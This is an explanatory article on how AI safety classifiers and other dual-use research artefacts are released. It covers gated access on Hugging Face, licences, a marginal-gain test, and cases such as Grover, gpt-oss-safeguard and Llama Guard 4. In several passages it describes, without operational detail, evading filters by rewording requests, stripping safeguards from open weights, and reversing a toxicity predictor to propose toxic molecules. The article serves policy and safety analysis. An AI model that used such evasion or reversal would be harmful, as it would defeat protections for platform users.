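# Gated access and licence restrictions for AI safety classifiers and other dual-use research artefacts

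## Safety classifiers, their weights and the ways to release them

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, images or other data as harmful or harmless, or scores how likely the data is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and social networks use these models to catch content such as threats, fraud, weapons instructions and child abuse images. Some developers keep their classifiers private, while others publish them for anyone to download. Many choose an option in between, such as asking people to fill in a form, checking who is applying, or attaching a licence that prohibits certain uses.

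Developers hesitate to release a classifier because it is a dual-use artefact, which means a model, dataset or piece of code made for protection or research that can also help someone cause harm. A spammer with a private copy of a spam filter can keep rewording a message until the filter lets it through. Some models can both produce harmful content and detect it. Grover, a language model built by Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington, writes fake news articles and is also unusually good at spotting the articles it writes. Giving defenders the best starting point for a detector therefore also meant giving them the generator. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) tested how well three detectors of the same size could tell the largest Grover's articles from human ones, a task on which guessing is right half the time. The Grover detector was right 79.5% of the time,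 against 70.1% for one built on OpenAI's GPT-2 and 68% for one built on Google's BERT. A larger Grover detector reached about 92%.

### What goes in and what comes out

A safety classifier takes the content to judge as input, often together with a list of what counts as harmful. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, takes a conversation and a list of categories such as hate or indiscriminate weapons. It outputs the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" and the codes of the categories that apply, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Other classifiers output a number, and the company using them picks the threshold above which it blocks content.

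Developers have traditionally trained safety classifiers on thousands of examples that people labelled safe or unsafe. The training data doesn't include the written policy, so the classifier has to infer it from the examples, and changing the policy means retraining. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that instead takes the policy as input along with the content and reasons about whether the content violates it. This approach is slower and needs more computing power, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still perform better.

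In a chatbot, a classifier can check the user's request before the main model answers, or check the answer before the user sees it. Checking requests stops a harmful exchange early, while checking answers lets the main model respond harmlessly to a bad request, in which case nothing needs to be blocked. In Meta's internal tests with Llama Guard 4, filtering requests reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but it also increased refusals more. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to find content related to the subject, then a slower reasoning model to review that content.

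Websites that accept uploads scan the files as they arrive. The older method for detecting child abuse images is hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images investigators already know. ROOST, which makes free safety software, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that classifiers can detect new images, which hash matching cannot do.

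Recall and the false positive rate describe how well a safety classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Meta reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% for Llama Guard 4 on English answers, on the page that also carries the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 chatbot answers were harmful, the classifier would flag 69 of them along with 99 of the 900 harmless answers, so 69 of its 168 flags would be right. The share of correct flags falls as harm gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were harmful, the classifier would catch about 7 and raise about 109 false alarms. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harm but also produces more false alarms.

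Outsiders often lack figures on how well a safety classifier performs. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote that platforms looking for new child abuse images had long relied on a few opaque classifiers, and that the makers were reluctant to be the first to publish evidence of how well these classifiers worked.

### Weights

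A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output for any given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights file can run, study and change the model without the developer's involvement.

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described three consequences of publishing a model's weights. First, people can adapt the model, including by removing its safeguards, with far less money and skill than it takes to train one from scratch. A model made by altering another model's weights or by training on its outputs is called a derived model. Second, people can run the model on their own machines. This suits a hospital or bank that must not send its data elsewhere, but it also means the developer cannot monitor how they use the model. Third, the developer cannot take the weights back. It can delete the file from Hugging Face, a site where developers share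 models, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on by other routes. The French company Mistral published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party controls it.

Hardware costs sometimes slow the spread of large models, but mostly not of classifiers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release (what a developer makes available) from access (who can use it in practice), and puts the graphics chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, at $200,000 or more. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, runs on a single chip. NTIA adds that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which matters for takedown requests. A small classifier on a private machine is therefore among the hardest models to take down.

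### From withheld to open

The release choices run roughly from most control to least.

| Choice | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nothing, or a written description | Everything, short of theft or someone else building the same thing |
| Hosted access | Results only: users send content in and the developer runs the classifier | Who has an account, what they may do with it, and when to cut them off |
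| Custodian | Weights or results, if an independent body that holds the material agrees | The choice of custodian and the rules at the outset |
| Manual review | Weights, after a person has decided on the request | Who gets a first copy |
| Automatic approval | Weights, as soon as the form is complete | The wording of the form and the licence, plus a list of names that nobody has checked |
| Open release | Weights, for anyone to download | Little beyond the next version |

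Gated access means releasing an artefact only to people who request it, give details about themselves and accept conditions. Requests may be reviewed manually or approved automatically, and the request form can look the same in both cases. The conditions are usually set out in a licence. A use restriction is a licence term that forbids particular purposes, such as commercial use. A no-redistribution clause forbids passing the artefact, and often anything made from it, to others. An open release has a licence with few or no use restrictions.

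A developer can move down the table over time, which is called staged release. It can later withdraw a hosted service, but it cannot take back weights it has handed out. A leak can also move a model down the table without the developer's consent. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, as Irene Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

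### Two meanings of "circumvention"

People who discuss these controls use "circumvention" for two separate acts, either of which can happen without the other. Evasion means getting harmful content past a safety classifier undetected, for example by rewording a request until a chatbot's filter lets it through. A licence breach means using or sharing an artefact in a way its licence forbids, such as selling a moderation service built on a research-only classifier.

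The remedies for evading a classifier and for breaching its terms of release have little in common. A developer can respond to evasion by retraining the classifier or adding another one behind it, and to a breach by sending a lawyer's letter. Evasion and breach overlap when someone obtains the weights under research terms and then uses them to practise evasion in private. Gated access or a licence could help against evasion mainly in such cases.

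### Where the practices come from

Most of these release practices go back to 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four research partners studied the larger versions, some of them under contract. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the contract, which barred partners from using the model commercially, passing it to third parties or publishing derivative works without permission, and required a safety review of every manuscript 30 days before submission. Grover's developers followed OpenAI's example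 that June, publishing the smaller versions and asking researchers to apply for the largest. Applicants stated their name, affiliation, job title and purpose. The terms in the University of Washington's *Application to download RealNews dataset* limit them to research or education and forbid profit and sharing. More than 30 research teams received the weights.

It is unclear whether either arrangement stopped anybody. OpenAI monitored online forums and found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but no sign that they were building anything. Solaiman and colleagues counted this in favour of full release, while acknowledging that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Students at Brown University had by then published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Zellers was sceptical of the Grover gate even while running it. In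 The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, he put the cost of training the largest version at $35,000, well within a serious adversary's means, and called checking every applicant "far from ideal" because it took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules alone. In September 2019 the team dropped the form for the weights, reasoning that other large language models were already public and little harm could follow. This is an argument about marginal gain, or what access adds to what a person could already do with other available tools.

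In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, set out the theory behind hosted release. He thought the debate had focused too narrowly on which information to share. Software is also a tool, and a developer can lend out the tool while keeping the information. This requires controls on who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, so that users cannot alter or rebuild the system to escape the use controls. Sharing part of the information is no substitute, because no amount of it allows only the good uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code for producing text, because they were concerned about offensive outputs. Users could produce no text unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the complete system. To the objection that hosting gives developers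 too much power, Shevlane replied that other bodies could make decisions about access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, had already suggested an early form of the custodian, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing their access after an unflattering finding.

Since then developers have tended to mix these options. OpenAI offers its Moderation classifiers as a hosted service and released gpt-oss-safeguard openly, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and deploy it. Its image classifier for child sexual abuse material, new in November 2026, is available only to organisations that apply and are approved. Forms and click-through licences have become routine for downloadable weights. Marginal gain has also become a common standard. NTIA adopted a version of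 it for judging whether government should restrict open weights, and most of the companies and groups that commented agreed. The agency also recognised that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release.

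## What defenders and attackers gain from having the weights

Many platforms need only hosted access to a safety classifier. Those that ask for the weights usually want to keep their data in house, choose what the classifier flags, spend less, or check how well it works. An attacker with the weights also gets privacy and can change the model, so the case for release depends on how much each side gains over the tools it already has.

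### What defenders gain

Safety classifiers process some of the most sensitive text an organisation holds, such as threats, reports of abuse and messages about self-harm. This is a strong reason to run them in house. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that regulations may limit how an organisation stores and transfers sensitive data. NTIA's *Public Safety* gives the example of SecurityBERT, a cyber-threat detector that its developers adapted from an open model. Companies can run it on sensitive data without involving an outside provider.

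A platform with the weights can also decide for itself what counts as harmful. A hosted classifier usually comes with its developer's categories, and customers can at best adjust the threshold, but a platform with the weights can retrain the model on its own examples. NTIA mentions online therapy chatbots, whose makers can add filters for harmful mental health content that the developer of a general model might never think of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the further example of languages with little training data, which commercial developers tend to neglect.

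This control comes with extra work. Tse and colleagues point out that retraining a chat model on ordinary data can accidentally weaken its safety training. A platform that retrains a classifier should expect similar side effects and test it again. A platform with its own copy also has to notice and install fixes itself, whereas the developer of a hosted classifier can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

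A platform can shrink an open model and tune it to one narrow job, which makes it cheaper to run. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics card with 16GB of memory, according to TechInformed, so a small company could afford the hardware. Running a reasoning classifier over a whole platform can still be expensive. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

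Outsiders who have the weights can also test a classifier without asking its maker, which matters because makers have been slow to publish their own figures. NTIA considers the weights insufficient for a thorough audit but necessary for most useful testing. Having the weights lets researchers repeat an old experiment on the same model, which they can't do with a hosted model once its developer retires it. Kapoor and colleagues caution that someone still has to do the testing, and that tracing a bias to its source requires the training data, which developers often don't release.

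### What attackers gain

People can misuse a safety classifier in four main ways:

- evasion, which someone with a private copy can practise where the developer cannot see it
- reversal, or turning a detector round so that it seeks what its developers built it to avoid
- sorting, or using the classifier to pick harmful material out of a large collection in order to keep it
- censorship and surveillance, or pointing the classifier at lawful speech and the people behind it

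The best-known case of reversal comes from drug research. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company, to speak about how people might misuse AI in drug discovery. To prepare, the company reversed a toxicity predictor it normally used to keep poisonous compounds out of its designs. Within hours its software had proposed 40,000 molecules predicted to be highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made any of the molecules, and the company's scientists and their co-authors published the result as a warning. They recommended that developers offer such models through hosted access and share code and data only on request.

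The study is good evidence that reversal can be easy, but weaker evidence of harm, because nobody tested whether the molecules were really toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, makes the same point. The company was also using its own software, so an access form or licence would not have stopped it, and the study doesn't show how often outsiders would try the same thing with a published model. Reversal is probably most worrying when a detector contains expert knowledge that few people have, as a toxicity predictor does. Reversing an insult detector would help bullies little, because they already know most of what it contains.

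An attacker can use a safety classifier unmodified to collect harmful material, by keeping the items that a platform would remove. This matters little for spam or insults, which are easy to find, but it matters more for material that is rare or hidden.

A government could also use a classifier for censorship or surveillance, which involve the same task of flagging posts but with a different target. It could block the flagged posts, or match them to account names and draw up a list of people. A classifier trained on one fixed policy, such as one on violent threats, would need retraining before it could find political dissent, but one that takes its policy as text input would only need a new policy.

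Sorting and censorship both need only the classifier's labels, so a misuser might manage with hosted access. The developer could close the account, but it would first have to notice the misuse, and a censor's stream of posts may look much like a moderator's. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI that looks for software flaws, where attackers and defenders make the same requests, so the developer of a closed model can't easily tell them apart.

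### The marginal-gain test

Much of this misuse could happen without any particular classifier. Under the marginal-gain test, a developer therefore counts only what its own release would add, and publishes the weights if

B > (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here B is the benefit to honest users, p₀ is the probability of misuse if the developer withholds the weights, p₁ is the probability if it publishes them, and D is the damage misuse would cause. B must also count only the improvement over tools honest users already have.

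Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for working out the right-hand side. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

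Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers have had such tools for years and defenders use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without any skill make images of a specific person, and plausible defences looked hard. The test therefore doesn't always favour release, and they acknowledge that its six steps can't settle a release decision, since they include no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risk.

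How much someone gains from having the weights depends heavily on what else is available to them. Suppose, for example, that a company has built a classifier for extremist propaganda and fears that a group will use it to gather propaganda on a large scale. All figures in this example are illustrative.

| Illustrative figures for one year | No comparable open classifier | Equally good open classifier on the market |
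|---|---|---|
| Benefit to honest users (B) | $2 million | $0.4 million |
| Chance of misuse if the company keeps the weights (p₀) | 2% | 8% |
| Chance of misuse if it publishes them (p₁) | 8% | 8.5% |
| Damage if misuse happens (D) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Added chance × damage | $3 million | $0.25 million |
| Result | Keep the weights | Publish |

If no comparable classifier is available, publishing adds 6 percentage points to the chance of misuse. The expected damage is $3 million, which exceeds the $2 million benefit. If an equally good classifier is already open, both the risk and the benefit of publishing fall. Most would-be misusers already have what they need, so the added chance of misuse falls to half a percentage point. Most honest users do too, so the benefit falls to the value of having a second tool to choose from or to run alongside the first. The company should now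 publish, but it gains only $150,000. Developers who say that "it's already out there" often forget that the benefit falls along with the risk.

Suppose, with the same figures, that manual review would prevent half of the added misuse but also lose a fifth of the benefit, because some honest applicants would give up or fail the check. If no comparable classifier were available, the benefit would be $1.6 million and the expected damage $1.5 million, so gated access would narrowly pass the test that open release failed. If a comparable classifier were openly available, the gate would achieve very little, because anyone refused access could download the other classifier.

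Nobody can measure p₀ and p₁ well. If there is no comparable classifier, the answer changes when the added chance reaches 4 percentage points ($2 million divided by $50 million), and a developer has no reliable way to tell 3 points from 6. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the tools people already have.

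A developer can at least measure what a model can do. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its general-purpose open models, in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber attacks. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" level of capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching it, so the company decided that release would not significantly advance what open models could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a less reassuring account of the same work, stressing that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that OpenAI's researchers thought the release could add some new capability. The two accounts are compatible but differ on how much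 a small addition should count.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. In the example, ten releases that each added half a point would raise the chance of misuse from 8% to 13%. If every developer had honestly compared benefit with damage, the total benefit would still exceed the total damage. This no longer follows if developers skip the comparison and ask only whether the added risk is small, or treat a rise too small to measure as zero. Grover's developers came close to doing this in 2019 when they dropped their application form because similar models were already public.

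Publishing a classifier's weights makes more difference in fields where few alternatives are available. Anyone can already download several classifiers for chatbot conversations, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, so one more of similar quality changes little. Platforms looking for new child abuse images have had only a few classifiers to choose from, all of them closed, so publishing the weights of a good one would matter much more to both defenders and attackers.

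### The case for open release: gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to a policy the user supplies. It comes in two sizes, under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and a few borderline examples. Policies of a few hundred words seem to work best. The model answers in whatever form the policy specifies, from a yes or no to a label with the rule it applied and a short explanation.

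OpenAI first developed the approach of supplying a policy at run time for its own use, in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often begins with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use the model. Rewriting a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier, which is the main reason for the approach. It also helps when a harm is too new for anyone to have collected thousands of examples, and it lets each platform write a policy for what it wants to catch. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. A platform can also test what a draft rule would flag before enforcing it.

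ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the release, presented it as a matter of principle. Its *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that closed systems concentrate risk and that organisations should be able to set their own content rules instead of adopting OpenAI's. ROOST also called the model a shared resource that nobody can ever withdraw. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety tools "should be available for all to study, modify and reuse".

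Outsiders can study the method behind Safety Reasoner, the filter that protects ChatGPT, but the model itself remains private. ROOST was therefore only partly right to describe the release as giving everyone access to study a moderation model now at work in some of the most consequential products. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the released models with Safety Reasoner on a hard test in which a model must judge each item correctly under several policies at once. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of the items entirely right, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got 46.3%. Keeping Safety Reasoner private probably made the release easier for OpenAI, since publishing a similar model reveals less than publishing the defence itself.

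The test also gives a rough idea of how much the release added for honest platforms and everyone else. Anyone who wanted a classifier that follows written policies could already have used the ordinary gpt-oss model, which OpenAI had published two months earlier under the same licence. The larger gpt-oss got 32.5% of the items right, so the safeguard version added about 14 percentage points. On an older and easier set of moderation examples, the gap between the two was only 2.5 points on a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

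The model might also help a censor. OpenAI advertises that it can apply any policy, including ones unrelated to safety, and it would presumably apply a ban on criticising the president much as it applies a ban on spam. Neither OpenAI nor ROOST discusses this in its announcement. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered use of the model as a chatbot, for instance whether it would write hateful content or give illegal advice. For the most serious dangers, OpenAI relied on its earlier tests of gpt-oss, reasoning that it had given the new models no extra training data on biology or cyber attacks. These checks are sensible for a language model, but they don't address misuse of a classifier. A censor might also tolerate more mistakes than an honest platform would, since a censor loses little by wrongly deleting a harmless post.

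However, there are signs of real but modest use. In August 2026, the model's Hugging Face page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, showed 5,595 downloads in a month. The larger version needs only one H100, but that is an expensive data-centre chip. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes a set of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, published in March 2026 for developers who would struggle to write their own.

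The case for releasing gpt-oss-safeguard is fairly good because close substitutes existed, OpenAI's own filter stayed private, and the model contains little specialist knowledge that its parent model lacked. The same case wouldn't apply to a classifier without substitutes, or to one that a company relies on directly for its own protection.

### Should a good defence survive publication?

Supporters of openness often borrow an argument from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a secure military system should be one that "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translation quoted in *Increased security through open source*, 2008). The modern version of his principle is that an encryption scheme should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. On this view, a classifier that works only while its weights are secret is not a good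 defence, and publishing it lets more people find its faults.

Researchers have applied the principle to machine learning. *WaveFake* (2021), which introduced a dataset for detecting fake speech, appeals to it in a note on releasing security research, and adds that the field now advises testing any proposed defence against attackers who know how it works. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) argues against relying on secrecy because it may not last. An insider can leak a model, and people can sometimes recover one from a device that runs it. Developers who rely on secrecy therefore need a plan in case the weights get out.

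The usual reply is that classifiers differ from ciphers. A cipher can stay secure after publication because its only secret is the key, which is short and easy to replace, and experts can estimate how much computing power an attacker would need without it. A classifier has no key and relies on patterns learned from examples, and it makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool it. Mathematical proof can't yet guarantee that a classifier is secure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, proofs that a model meets a safety requirement don't scale to large models, and they rely on the model facing the same conditions in use as in testing.

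Kerckhoffs's principle is that developers shouldn't depend on secrecy alone, but publishing a classifier still usually gives attackers some help. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argues that secrecy helps most against a first attack, and where attackers can't learn from earlier attempts, whether their own or other people's. By that reasoning, secrecy should do more to protect a classifier that helps police sort through a seized hard drive, where no outsider sees the results, than one that removes posts in public.

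A developer can also publish the classifier and keep other parts of the defence private. A platform that uses gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, can write its own policy, add other checks behind the classifier and change both whenever it likes. The private parts work somewhat like a secret key, but less reliably, because people can guess at a policy from what the platform removes.

Evidence from a neighbouring field, the detection of web trackers, is mildly encouraging. Rieder, Raschke and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed three decades of research on detecting this hidden code, which follows people from site to site. Tracker makers regularly adapt to avoid detection, yet the detectors in the published studies have consistently scored in the 80s or 90s out of 100. So detection can work well even when research is published and opponents are actively trying to evade it. However, the review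 didn't compare open detectors with secret ones, and a missed tracker does far less damage than a missed weapons recipe.

### The objection that release is permanent

Nobody can reverse an open release, and this objection remains even when the numbers look good. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open models come with "no undo button", and want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. In their view, the absence of widespread catastrophe so far doesn't show that open release is safe, because models are improving quickly and the evidence of harm may come too late. ROOST sees this permanence as a benefit, since a small platform can build on gpt-oss-safeguard without worrying that OpenAI will change its mind.

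Much of the disagreement is about who has to produce the evidence. Özcan and colleagues put the burden on the developer that wants to publish. Kapoor and colleagues come closer to putting it on those who warn of danger, since they treat a study that skips the comparison with existing tools as insufficient evidence of added risk. When evidence is as limited as it is for classifiers, whoever has to produce it tends to lose the argument. Publication is permanent, which favours some caution, because a developer that waits can still publish next year. But honest users go without the tool in the meantime, which in the example would cost them $2 million a year.

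Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restriction can move a risk instead of reducing it, because people who can't get a model through official channels may turn to unmonitored ones. He cites, among other evidence, a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using banned AI tools. The survey concerns general chatbots, which employees want for their own work. It may be weak evidence about safety classifiers, which few people would try to get through unofficial channels. A small forum that can't get a good classifier is more likely to use a worse one or no filter at all, and a developer that leaves this out of B will underestimate the harm of withholding the weights.

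## How an access gate works

Many access gates for safety classifiers run on Hugging Face's software. They differ mainly in a few settings that the developer chooses, which determine whether anyone reads an application.

### A request on Hugging Face

A model on Hugging Face is open unless its author switches on access requests. According to the site's guide, *Gated models*, users who want the files must then share their username and email address with the author. The author can add fields to the request form, such as free text, tick boxes, dates, a list of countries or a menu of purposes. Requests are approved automatically by default, but the author can change the setting to manual and decide on each one.

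Applicants need a Hugging Face account and must apply through a web browser. With automatic approval, they get access to the files immediately. With manual approval, the request joins a pending list, and Hugging Face emails the author either immediately or once a day. The author, not Hugging Face, accepts or rejects the request. A rejected user can't apply again unless the author resets the request. The author can also admit people who never applied, and can cut off any user at any time without notice, even one who was approved automatically.

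On Hugging Face, authors can write a script that accepts "manual" access requests according to their own rules, so a person doesn't always decide. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, users had to apply on Meta's own website. Other authors use scripts to admit people who have paid.

Approval always goes to an individual user, never to a whole organisation. If ten engineers at a company want a gated model, all ten can apply, or one can download it and share the files with the others, in which case the author's list shows only one name. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, organisations with a paid plan can group their models and datasets so that one approval gives a user access to the whole group, including anything added later.

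Developers often download models with a script, which has to supply an access token, a string of characters tied to the user's account. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* explains that a "read" token covers everything the account can read, while a "fine-grained" token can cover just one model. Anyone who has a token can use it, so it identifies the account but not the person downloading the model. The token is needed only for the download, so cutting off a user later prevents only further downloads, such as the next version.

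### Three gates compared

WildGuard is a classifier from AI2, a non-profit research institute in the United States. It judges whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. Anyone can see the names and sizes of its files, but must fill in a form to open them. Applicants give their name, affiliation, state or country, email address and intended use. They also tick four boxes to confirm that they know the model may contain or produce harmful material, will use it for research under AI2's guidelines, accept the privacy policy, and have answered truthfully. Access is then "automatically granted", according to AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard*, so a false name should also work. The form describes the model as "low risk", and if that is right, AI2 has little reason to have staff review applications.

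Meta's form for Llama Guard 4 is stricter than AI2's. It asks applicants for their full legal name, their date of birth and the full name of their organisation "with all corporate identifiers" and without acronyms. Applicants who ignore these instructions may lose access to this model and others on Hugging Face, and they can't correct the form after sending it. A company would need a legal name and date of birth to check applicants against a sanctions list, and the licence requires users to obey trade laws. But Meta doesn't say on its page whether it runs such a check, or whether a person or a script decides who gets access, so it is unclear whether its checking is also stricter than AI2's.

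The strictest of the three gates protects two datasets from Maastricht University, which contain escort adverts from Backpage, a classified-ads website that US authorities later seized. Researchers use them to train models that recognise adverts by the same author, so that investigators can link the adverts of a trafficking network. IDTraffickers has 87,595 text adverts, and MATCHED has 27,619 texts and 55,115 images from seven US cities. The same data could help someone identify or harass the people in the adverts. The university's researchers masked phone numbers and email addresses but left escorts' working names and locations in the text, because software for removing them made too many mistakes. They did not blur the images, because that would have hidden the visual patterns that the models learn from.

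Saxena (2024) explains in *MATCHED* that the data stays on the university's servers and the public catalogue holds only a description. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and a data-handling agreement, which forbid them to share the data or use it commercially. *IDTraffickers* (2023), which introduced the first dataset, had already promised such agreements. Saxena (2026) adds in *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* that an ethics committee evaluates each application. For MATCHED, the committee considers whether the research goals are legitimate and whether the applicant's security is good enough. The code for IDTraffickers is public, so the gate restricts only the data.

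Verifying an answer means comparing it with something outside the form, such as a university's staff page. The three gates differ more in verification than is apparent from their forms.

| | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 | IDTraffickers and MATCHED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nobody, since approval is automatic | Meta, by a method it doesn't describe | An ethics committee |
| What somebody verifies | Only that the applicant has an account and has completed the form | Unknown | The purpose of the research and, for MATCHED, the applicant's security |
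| What the developer merely records | Name, affiliation, location, email, purpose and promises | Possibly everything: legal name, date of birth, organisation | Promises about what the applicant will do later |

An access committee can establish that an applicant works at a real university and has a locked server, but it can't verify what the applicant will do with the data later. The agreements are there to cover that gap.

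Hugging Face offers one check of its own, which lets authors who are not allowed to distribute a model in the European Union block visitors whose IP address appears to be there. An IP address is better evidence of a visitor's location than a country the visitor picks from a menu, although the visitor can disguise the address with a virtual private network.

### What an unchecked record is good for

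Hugging Face gives the author each applicant's username, name and email address, along with the time and status of the request. These details have some value even if nobody has checked them.

The clearest use for the contact list a gate collects is sending warnings. If AI2 discovered that WildGuard missed a whole class of attacks, it could write to everyone on its list, which the developer of an ungated model can't do. The list should be fairly accurate for this purpose, because honest users have no reason to give a false address and may well want the warning, but it wouldn't include people who got the files from a colleague.

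A form may also deter some people. Someone curious about misusing a classifier may hesitate to type in a name and tick a box promising good conduct, and an employee may consider whether the company's lawyers would object. A determined attacker can open a new account under a false name in minutes, so this deterrence probably works best on people who would have done little harm anyway.

A leak is easier to trace when the list of recipients is short. If a restricted dataset turns up on a public forum and twelve people have signed for it, the university can ask each of them. If 50,000 accounts have downloaded a classifier, the list is nearly useless, because every copy is identical and a leaked one can't be matched to an account. A developer could mark each copy differently, but Hugging Face's guide to gating mentions no such feature. The record is also most reliable for honest users, who are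 the least likely to need tracing.

### How many mistakes a reviewer makes

Having a person review applications should work better than only recording them. How much better depends on how many applicants are malicious. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a classifier and 20 of them mean harm. The reviewer is fairly good, refusing 60% of the malicious applicants and only 10% of the honest ones.

| Illustrative figures | Malicious | Honest | Total |
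|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 12 | 998 | 1,010 |
| Admitted | 8 | 8,982 | 8,990 |

The reviewer admits 8 malicious applicants and refuses 998 honest ones. Only 12 of the 1,010 refusals, or about 1.2%, are correct. Classifiers for rare harms produce a similar excess of false alarms. At ten minutes per application, reviewing 10,000 applications takes about 1,670 hours, or 42 weeks of full-time work.

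The reviewer refuses about 83 honest people for every malicious one, so review is worthwhile only if keeping out one malicious person prevents more harm than turning away 83 honest people causes, even ignoring the reviewer's wages. That is unlikely for a classifier when similar ones are openly available, but possible for one that contains rare expert knowledge.

A gate's effectiveness also depends on whether the harm grows with the number of malicious users or needs only one of them. If 20 malicious people apply and each would run a separate scam, a reviewer who catches 60% of malicious applicants prevents about 60% of the scams. If any one of them would post the weights publicly, the reviewer probably prevents nothing. The chance of refusing all 20 is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, assuming that the decisions are independent. To have even a 50% chance of refusing them all, the reviewer would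 need to catch about 97% of malicious applicants.

These figures are also based on one application per person. A refused attacker can apply again under another name, and if each attacker applied up to three times, about 16 of the 20 would gain access. An honest researcher is less likely to use a false name, so a rule against applying twice mostly restricts honest people.

Manual review works better when few people apply and a larger share of them are malicious. If 50 people asked for a dataset and one was malicious, the same reviewer would turn away about 8 honest applicants for every malicious one, instead of 83. Reviewing all 50 would take about a day, so the reviewer would have time to phone a referee or ask about security, and would make fewer mistakes. This is a good reason for Maastricht to use a committee and for AI2 not to use one.

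### What gates cost honest users

Refused applicants often don't learn why. Hugging Face allows a reason of up to 200 characters but doesn't require one. Stanford's Shah Lab, which shares medical models with people who supply details such as valid ethics training, was rejecting some applicants for errors in their forms. In the forum post *Gated Models*, the lab reported that it could find nowhere on the website to enter a reason, and that a reason sent by script didn't appear on the applicant's page. An applicant with an easily fixed error therefore sees only a refusal and can't reapply unless the lab intervenes.

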